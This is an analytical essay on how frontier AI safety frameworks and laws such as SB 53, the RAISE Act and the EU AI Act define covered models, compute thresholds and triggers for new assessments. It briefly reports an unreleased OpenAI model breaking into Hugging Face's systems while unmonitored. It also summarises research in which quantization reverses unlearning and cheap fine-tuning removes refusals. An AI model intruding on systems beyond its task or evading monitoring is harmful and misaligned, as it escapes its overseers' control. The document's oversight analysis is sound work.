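# When a New AI Model Needs a Fresh Safety Assessment: Defining Covered Models, Deployments and Triggers So That Outsiders Can Check

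## What scope and trigger clauses do, and what an auditor needs from them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. Such risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. A framework does not have to cover everything a company makes, so a scope clause specifies which models and uses it covers. Triggers determine when a new assessment is due, which may be after an event such as a release, after a measured change such as a rise in test scores, or on a set date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements they share.

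Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force as version 3.4 since July 8, 2026, commits the company, which makes the Claude models, to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis in a few cases, chiefly when it releases a model it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

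OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) provides for tests of the company's models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." if no existing OpenAI report on safeguards addresses the deployment's risks.

### From training run to release

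In pretraining, the developer feeds a network very large amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well what comes next. Post-training then turns this predictor into a usable assistant or agent, partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. In its framework, OpenAI cites advances in reasoning that can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm" to explain why it now releases better models more often. A model can therefore become much more capable without a new pretraining run, and a rule that counted only those runs would miss the change.

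During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points. Testing may start on early checkpoints. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes material in which OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, worked with snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training for several months before the launch. They therefore worked with several different versions of what the public knows as one model.

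Developers can also make derived models from a finished one. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of data. Distillation trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the original's outputs. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. A derived model may be weaker than the original, stronger in one field, or nearly identical to it.

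Developers start using a model before they release it. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's development and use into research, in which staff train and test it inside closed-off computer environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which people outside the company get access. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. External deployment can itself involve several steps. A developer can open a model to a few trusted customers, then to subscribers, then to everyone, and later release an updated checkpoint under the same product name. Somebody has to decide which of those steps require a fresh assessment.

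### What a framework promises, and to which models

Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached a capability threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If the model has reached the level OpenAI calls High, the company may deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

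Each link in the chain depends on the one before. If a model falls outside the scope clause, there are no test results and no report, nobody can find that it crossed a threshold, and the company owes no safeguards. The company has broken no promise, however dangerous the model may be. The same is true of a model that is in scope but sets off no trigger. Under Anthropic's policy, such a model is left until the next scheduled Risk Report, which may be more than six months away if the model was released just after the previous report's cutoff date.

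A developer cannot assess everything afresh, because it produces far more checkpoints and variants than it could study in depth. Anthropic reports that an earlier rule with a three-month interval led its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. In its recommendations for the industry, it also accepts that one analysis might cover a broad category of models. Every framework therefore needs to distinguish releases that require a new assessment from those that do not.

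OpenAI decides whether a deployment needs testing by forecasting whether it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. This is more or less what the tests are meant to establish, so if the forecast is too low, the tests that would have corrected it never take place. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that monitoring was not running on the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Monitoring is a safeguard and not an assessment, but OpenAI made the same kind of error by reserving a protection for models it believed to be capable and misjudging this one.

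On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the document's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by the end of November. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it still applied the existing framework to its model Astra and found that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. OpenAI had written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for training runs. Version 2 therefore remains the text to read, but an outsider who wants to know OpenAI's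 whole current practice must also read several later posts and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. That separate document covers legal duties in California and the European Union and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, depends on legal thresholds of computing power.

### What auditors require of a standard

Accountants have long dealt with the general problem in assurance engagements, where an independent practitioner compares some matter with a set of criteria and reports the result to readers who cannot check for themselves. The international standard for such work outside the audit of historical accounts is ISAE 3000 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Its American counterpart is section AT-C 105 of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' attestation standards. Under either standard, a practitioner should turn down the job if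 the criteria are not "suitable". The two standards list similar requirements for suitability, four in the American one and five in the international one.

| ISAE 3000 | AT-C 105 | Applied to a trigger for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | The answer helps a reader decide how far to trust a release |
| Completeness | Completeness | The wording leaves out no factor that could change that decision |
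| Reliability | Measurability | Different reviewers with the same facts reach reasonably consistent answers |
| Neutrality | Objectivity | The wording does not tilt the answer toward the developer |
| Understandability | No separate entry | Readers of the report can follow what the reviewer checked |

The guidance attached to ISAE 3000 expressly rules out using vague descriptions of expectations, or one individual's judgment based on personal experience, as criteria. It also says a practitioner may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised expert body with an open procedure, unless something indicates otherwise. A safety framework gets no such presumption because the company writes it itself.

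Scope and trigger clauses can still call for judgment. Auditors use it all the time, and the test of reliability is only that different practitioners in similar circumstances should reach reasonably similar results. This matters because developers defend open wording by saying that judgment is unavoidable. OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) proposes shared industry standards built on capability thresholds and acknowledges that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". An auditor could agree and still ask what is being judged, what evidence is used, and whether a second person would reach the same result.

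### A vague sentence and a precise one

A vague trigger might read, "We will carry out a new assessment when a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors." A precise one might read, "Before we give anyone outside the company access to a model, we will complete a full assessment if its effective compute is at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, or if more than six months have passed since the date on that model's assessment report." A full assessment is the complete set of tests and the written risk judgment, rather than a quick screening. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a fourfold rise equals the gain from four times as much computing power.

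Suppose a developer launches a model in March, with a full assessment dated February 20. On July 15 it launches a successor that uses the same pretrained network but has had a further round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The successor's effective compute is 1.5 times that of the March model. Its score on a programming test has risen from 60 to 75 percent, and its score on a biology test has not changed.

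Under the vague sentence, one reviewer will call fifteen points significant, another will point to the flat biology score, and a third will ask whether "predecessors" includes a stronger model that the company never released. None of them is wrong, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Under the precise sentence, no assessment is due, because 1.5 is less than four and July 15 is less than six months after February 20. An assessment would have been due if the developer had waited until September 1. Any reviewer with the compute records and the dated report will reach these same answers.

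The precise sentence also has a fault. Extra training on programming may turn a harmless model into a capable attacker of computer networks, yet the July release goes through without a fresh assessment. In the auditors' terms, the precise sentence is reliable but incomplete, while the vague one could catch the danger but offers no assurance that it will. Developers therefore have a reasonable argument against precise triggers. When Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024, it explained that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be more conservative than the real danger warrants. Those were tests for dangerous capability, not triggers, but the reasoning applies to triggers too.

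A developer can use both numbers and judgment. Numbers can set a minimum, with judgment allowed to add assessments but not remove them. Anthropic's policy partly works this way. The company decides which internally deployed models to cover in a Risk Report based on its view of their risks, but it must include at least any internal model that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". "Large-scale" is a loose term, but it still narrows the room for argument.

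### Four questions for any clause

The July release shows where a clause can come apart, and each weak point yields a question.

1. Which object is covered?
2. Which event or measurement counts?
3. Compared with what, or counted from when?
4. What record shows the answer?

The object may be a checkpoint, a model under a product name, a family of derived models, or a model together with its tools. If a clause doesn't specify which, a developer can assess one thing and release another. The event or measurement triggers the duty, and a word like "significantly" refers to a measurement without giving its scale. A comparison needs a reference model, the earlier model used to measure the increase, and an interval needs a starting date. If the reference is always the latest release, a long series of small changes may never trigger the duty, even if the last model is very different from the first.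 The record is the evidence a reviewer could point to afterwards, such as a compute log, a dated report, or a signed determination (the developer's recorded decision that a clause does or does not apply).

The Next Web reports that after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI made its new monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above", Sol being an earlier OpenAI model, and for all inference (running a model after training) with tools on Astra from August 7. The part about Astra is fully specified: the object is Astra, the event is a run with tools, the count starts on August 7, and the usage logs would show whether the monitor was on. The part about Sol gives a reference model but no measurement. Before anyone can know whether the rule applies, somebody at OpenAI must decide whether a model in training has reached Sol's level, in which abilities and by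 which test, and that decision is uncomfortably close to the one that went wrong in July.

### No answer, or an answer that only the developer can see

The first three questions are about the wording of a clause, and the fourth is about evidence. ISAE 3000 also separates the two, requiring both suitable criteria and that the practitioner expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion.

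A clause is indeterminate if careful people with all the facts could still disagree about whether it applies. The vague sentence above is indeterminate, and full access to the company's servers would not settle the disagreement. Such clauses need new wording. A clause is hidden if there is a definite answer about whether it applies but only the developer has the facts. The precise sentence is hidden from anyone without the compute records, although anyone can check its six-month limit once the developer publishes the date of each assessment. Outsiders can check a hidden clause only if the developer publishes the relevant facts or an outsider has the right to inspect them.

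Anthropic's trigger for an analysis between reports applies to a released model that "we determine" is significantly more capable. Without the words "we determine", the clause would be indeterminate. With them it has a definite answer, because Anthropic either made that determination or did not, but the answer is about an event inside the company rather than about the model. OpenAI does much the same by giving its Safety Advisory Group the final determination wherever coverage is ambiguous. Such wording helps staff by settling who decides, but a reviewer can confirm only that a decision exists and has nothing to test it against.

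Outsiders' access has recently improved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with the researchers responsible, as each evaluation requires. People with that access could check many of the clauses that depend on information hidden from the public. But none of the tasks that ITPro describes is to check whether an assessment was due. Apollo will study whether models could work covertly against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

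Anthropic comes closer to such a check by promising to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could easily establish whether a Risk Report came out on time. Checking the analyses due between reports would be harder, because the policy does not expressly require Anthropic to record a decision that a release needs no analysis. A missing record could mean either that Anthropic considered the release and decided it needed none, or that it never considered the question.

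## Which models are covered: compute thresholds and the word "frontier"

A scope clause can define the models it covers by a number or by a description. California, New York and the European Union use the amount of computation that went into training a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally. Outsiders usually can't see how much computation went into a model, and the word "frontier" may be too vague for them to determine which models are covered.

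### The numbers in the laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as one that is built to produce general-purpose output, can be adapted to many different tasks, and was trained on broad data using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

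New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original covered a model only if it had used more than 10^26 operations and its compute had cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Because computation gets cheaper as chips improve, a model could eventually have exceeded the compute threshold but cost too little to be covered. Besides adopting California's definition, the amended version uses revenue instead of compute to identify the "large frontier developers" that owe additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align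 More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which chiefly means models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because such capabilities are hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, has them. The European Commission (2025) explains this presumption in its guidelines for providers, the companies that put models on the market. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold lacks these capabilities, but it must supply the evidence and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

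A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

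### How an outsider would check the count

The Commission's guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute, and a reviewer with access to the developer's records could check one estimate against the other.

1. The reviewer identifies the large pretraining run in which the model began, and lists everything the developer did to the model afterwards.
2. From the hardware logs, the reviewer calculates C = N × L × H × U. Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak they reached.
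3. From the training settings, the reviewer calculates C ≈ 6 × P × D. Here P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the weights should change. This shortcut suits large dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.
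4. The reviewer repeats the calculation for each later round of training, and adds the compute that produced any private training data.
5. The reviewer compares the total with the threshold and allows for error.

Utilisation, U, is the difficult figure to establish in the second step. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, for 49 days. The run uses about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 35 percent utilisation, 8.4 × 10^25 at 40 percent and 9.4 × 10^25 at 45 percent. Someone who knew from invoices and news reports how many chips ran and for how long would still not know which total was right.

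The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it, and the estimate would still be acceptable. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. In a notification, they must give the total to two significant figures and explain how they reached it. The Commission can check that record, but the public generally can't because the Commission must protect the trade secrets in it.

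### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It says it cannot give an exhaustive list, but it decides several common cases.

| Use of compute | Must the provider count it in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including data the developer discards |
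| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Failed experiments that contribute only lessons for the staff | No |
| Safety tests and red-teaming | No |

California's definition expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention most of the other items in the table. A developer near 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether, for example, the compute used to generate training data was part of "training".

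Even the European rules leave room for dispute over synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find those ten. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, the Commission doesn't count its compute. A developer that tries ten ways of generating data and keeps the output of one could exclude the other nine as failed experiments, while an auditor could count them as discarded samples. If each attempt used the same compute, the auditor's total for synthetic data would be ten times the developer's.

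In reinforcement learning, the compute used to update the weights plainly counts. The compute used to generate the model's attempts at its tasks appears to count too, since those attempts are private data generated for its own training. The grader that scores them is often another model, and the developer may leave out the compute used to train it. The compute used to run the grader is not on the Commission's list, although the general rule seems to include it.

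If a pretraining run goes wrong and engineers restart it from an earlier checkpoint, the abandoned steps add nothing to the final weights, so the developer can reasonably leave them out of the compute total. But the chips still performed those operations, so an auditor who works from hardware logs will get a higher total than one who works from parameters and tokens, and will need the engineers' records to explain the difference.

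The largest omission is the compute used to train the larger model in distillation. A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, spend 4 × 10^24 generating private answers from it, and spend 3 × 10^24 training a small model on those answers. The small model's total would be 7 × 10^24, below the European threshold, even though it learned from a model trained with 30 times the threshold. The Commission has a fair reason for leaving out the larger model's training, because counting it would put even a very weak phone model over the threshold whenever its teacher was. But the rule makes compute a poor guide to how capable a distilled model is.

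### A model that crosses the line only in post-training

In a hypothetical case, a developer pretrains a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts totalling 12 trillion tokens, and the developer updates the weights on the best quarter of them, 3 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six.

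| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.8 × 10^13) | 8.4 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) | 0.9 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

If only pretraining counted, this would not be a frontier model in California. The law also counts reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, but the total passes the threshold only when the attempts in the last row are included. A developer who read "reinforcement learning" to mean only the weight updates would stop at 9.3 × 10^25 and conclude that the law did not apply. The plainer reading includes the attempts, since reinforcement learning requires them, but an auditor would want the rule in writing.

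None of this affects the result in Europe, where pretraining alone puts the model far over the threshold. How compute is counted matters only for models close to a threshold, and matters a great deal for those, because a 5 percent excess is much smaller than the error the Commission tolerates.

### "Every frontier model"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers four kinds of deployment: "every frontier model", agentic systems (those that carry out long tasks on their own) that substantially advance the capability frontier, existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, and updated or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. It does not define "frontier model" but gives two examples, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The term might mean the most capable model OpenAI has, a model close to the best in the industry, or a model that can do something new, and both examples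 fit all three meanings.

The meaning of "frontier" was publicly disputed in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety testing. TechCrunch reported that a company spokesperson had explained the omission by saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". If the term means the company's most capable model, the claim was defensible, since OpenAI already offered the larger GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o1. If it means a model close to the industry's best, the answer depends on which rivals and tests one picks. OpenAI did not publish the training compute, so outsiders could not have checked GPT-4.1 against a compute threshold either, but OpenAI could have done so from its own records.

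OpenAI may have run the tests even though it published no card, because testing a model and publishing the results are separate duties. In its current framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", another phrase it does not define. That version is dated April 15, 2025, the day after GPT-4.1 came out, so the release did not breach it. European law would not have settled the matter quickly, because providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, even for models above 10^25 FLOP.

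### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the word "frontier" with a numerical meaning. It covers frontier models as California defines them, which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and general-purpose models with systemic risk as the EU defines them. OpenAI's other framework uses "frontier model" without defining it.

OpenAI says the two documents have different purposes. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets its legal obligations, and it uses the Preparedness Framework to set its own approach, which may go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. The Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people,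 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Governance Framework also includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit that definition.

Keeping the two documents separate may have another advantage for OpenAI. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) says that SB 53 requires developers to implement the protocols they disclose and allows the state's Attorney General to enforce the law. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. Promises that appear only in the other document may therefore be harder to enforce, although OpenAI does not give this as a reason for the separation.

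The two scopes only partly overlap. A general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the Frontier Governance Framework because of the European presumption, even if OpenAI sees no plausible chance that it will reach a dangerous capability. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that is unusually good at biology falls below every legal threshold, and the Preparedness Framework covers it only if OpenAI recognises the danger in advance.

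OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that the models the framework covers go through automated evaluations before deployment. This partly makes up for the Preparedness Framework's reliance on forecasts. If OpenAI released a new model above a legal threshold today, it would have to run those evaluations whether or not the company called the model "frontier".

### Whether compute is the right measure

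Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training a model, when nobody can yet test the model for dangerous abilities. A regulator can therefore know about the model before there is anything dangerous to release. Staff who are too optimistic about a model's safety also cannot lower the compute figure by arguing that the model is safe.

Post-training makes the early compute estimate less reliable. The developer in the worked example might have estimated 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP when planning its pretraining run and reasonably concluded that California's law would not apply. Providers below the threshold must, according to the Commission, keep monitoring their actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. That works if the developer keeps a running total, which is easier than repeating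 a full set of capability tests.

The more serious objection is that compute is only loosely related to danger. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its guidelines describe a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, and so is not a general-purpose model even though it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that normally indicates one. It is more worrying when a threshold misses a capable model. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally less capable model. A threshold between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5.

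Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the threshold only selects which models to examine. Including a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing, and in the EU the provider can contest the classification. It is worse to miss a dangerous model, and counting operations won't reveal the mistake. The European Commission can designate models below the EU threshold to correct such mistakes. California's definition has no similar provision, so a developer there also needs a capability test if it wants to catch these models.

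Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European threshold reflects the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were about to pass it. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new vote on the whole law. In California, the Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature on refining the scope.

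Raising the compute threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would also exempt some models that are as dangerous as before. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that could give such help in 2025 will still be able to in 2027, even if it is no longer called a frontier model. If better methods let a developer build the same ability with a tenth of the compute, the new model may fall below even the old compute threshold. Regulators who raise the threshold therefore need another way to cover models below it that have dangerous abilities.

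## When a fine-tuned, distilled or updated model counts as a new one

After a developer assesses a model, it soon has derived models to consider too, including versions that customers fine-tune for their own work. If none of these needed an assessment, a developer could assess a harmless model and then release a dangerous one derived from it. Existing rules base the need for a new assessment on the original model's test results, the extent or cost of the change, or a comparison of the two models' scores.

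### What each kind of change can do

| Change | Possible effect on dangerous abilities |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | Raises ability in the field of the examples, or weakens the habit of refusing |
| Further reinforcement learning | Can raise ability sharply where success is easy to score, as in programming and hacking |
| Continued pretraining on more raw text | Adds knowledge that the parent lacked |
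| Distillation | Usually leaves the student model weaker than its teacher, but can make it much stronger than it was |
| Merging the weights of several models | Can bring together abilities from different parents |
| Quantization | Usually costs a little ability, with exceptions |

Quantization involves no new training, but it can largely reverse unlearning, a procedure meant to make a model forget chosen material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. Models treated with these methods retained an average of 21 percent of the material at full precision and 83 percent after quantization to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes. A developer that relied on unlearning to keep a model below a danger threshold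 could undo that work by quantizing the model.

Fine-tuning can also change the risk without adding any ability. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and made it much less likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI partly allows for this by running its capability tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The capability results may therefore still hold after such a change, but an assessment of safeguards that depended on refusals would not.

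One update can also move different risks in different directions. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* interprets OpenAI's results for its November 2026 models as a slight decline on the tests for High biological capability and a small net gain on those for Critical. The gain in cybersecurity was large. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in an internal OpenAI test built on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who asked only whether the new model was "more capable" overall could miss the large change in cybersecurity.

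### OpenAI's "unexpectedly significant" gains

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" as one example of a covered deployment. The word "unexpectedly" makes coverage depend on a forecast. OpenAI does not specify who makes the forecast, when, or whether anyone has to write it down.

Suppose engineers train an update on hacking exercises and expect its test score to rise from 40 to 65 percent, and it rises to 66. The gain is large, but the engineers expected almost all of it, so the clause does not cover the update. If they expect another update to stay at 40 percent and it reaches 50, the clause may cover it, even though it is less capable than the first.

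OpenAI could fairly answer that this is only an example, and that a planned leap towards a threshold would still fall under its general test, the plausible chance of reaching one. The clause on unexpected gains would then cover updates that nobody thought worth testing. That is a sensible reading, but the clause can only catch those updates if somebody measures them anyway. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes "lighter-touch" evaluations that could measure them, and lists the release of an updated model as a possible occasion. However, OpenAI says only that it "may" conduct these evaluations "from time to time".

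Under a footnote to the Preparedness Framework, models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from one "previously determined not to cross a High capability threshold" will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. "Safety measures" could mean safeguards, tests or both. The clause to which the footnote belongs covers only unexpected increases, but the footnote omits "unexpectedly", so a large, expected gain removes the exemption even though the clause doesn't cover it.

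The footnote also treats all parent models below High alike, however close they came to it. Suppose a score of 70 indicates that a model may have reached High, and further training raises scores by 40 percent of their starting value. A parent that scores 40 would then produce a descendant that scores 56, well below 70, while a parent that scores 60 would produce one that scores 84. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI calls any single round of capability testing "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which is a good reason to be careful about letting descendants inherit the result, particularly from a parent that scored just below the threshold.

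### Parents above the threshold

OpenAI wrote the footnote in April 2025, when it believed that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks. That is no longer true of its newest models. GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* explains that a model meets this threshold if it can either find and develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The footnote has no rule for a model distilled from one that meets this threshold.

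The general test has to fill the gap, and it allows two answers. A distilled Astra would plainly have a chance of reaching High in cybersecurity, so whether the framework applies depends on whether an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. If the small model runs behind the same filters and monitoring as Astra, OpenAI could conclude that the old report is enough. That would fit the framework's statement that many deployments will need few new safeguards. But a Safeguards Report concerns a given deployment and includes evidence of how well the safeguards work, and that evidence may not hold for a model with different weights. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol both resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI had to adjust the boundaries of what they refuse.

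A parent model can be above one threshold and below another. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but that only Astra was High in AI self-improvement. The footnote's phrase "a High capability threshold" leaves unclear whether a model distilled from Sol would qualify. It would if the parent needs to be below High in only one category, but not if the parent must be below High in every category. Applying the footnote separately to each category makes more sense, because a parent's weakness in AI research doesn't mean its descendants will be weak at hacking.

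Some parent models have no determination. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. A student model trained on Astra's outputs that week would have had a parent of unknown status. The footnote exempts only descendants of a model already found to be below High, so as worded it would not have exempted the student.

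OpenAI has gone further than the wording of its framework requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists in its contents a Preparedness Assessment covering all three of the framework's risk areas, even though the version number suggests a minor update. The assessment was worth doing because Astra became the first publicly released OpenAI model that was High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra "our new frontier model" and Sol an efficient model for everyday work, yet Sol scored 50.5 percent on the Chrome and V8 test, far above the previous flagship. If OpenAI had applied its scope clause by product label, Astra would have been covered as a frontier model, but Sol's coverage could have depended on whether anyone had expected that score.

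### California's "substantially modified version"

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. This is a duty to publish, but it also puts pressure on the developer to assess modified models, because without an assessment it would have nothing to summarise.

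The law does not define "substantially modified". Its definition of a frontier model mentions "material modifications" only to say which compute counts toward the total. No state agency appears to have issued guidance on what "substantially modified" means. The Legislature instead left the decision to the companies, requiring a large developer's published framework to describe how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

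This could work well, because a company that had to write down its own criterion could pick one suited to its models, and outsiders could then hold the company to it. But OpenAI's framework for this purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28, does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". The closest it comes to a criterion is a passage on updating reports when a model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training", and OpenAI limits that passage to models subject to the EU AI Act. A reader in California therefore has only the ordinary meaning of the words to judge whether a future GPT-6.3 would be a substantially modified GPT-6.2, and that meaning does not determine whether a ten-point change on a hacking test is substantial.

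### Reusing an assessment under the European Code

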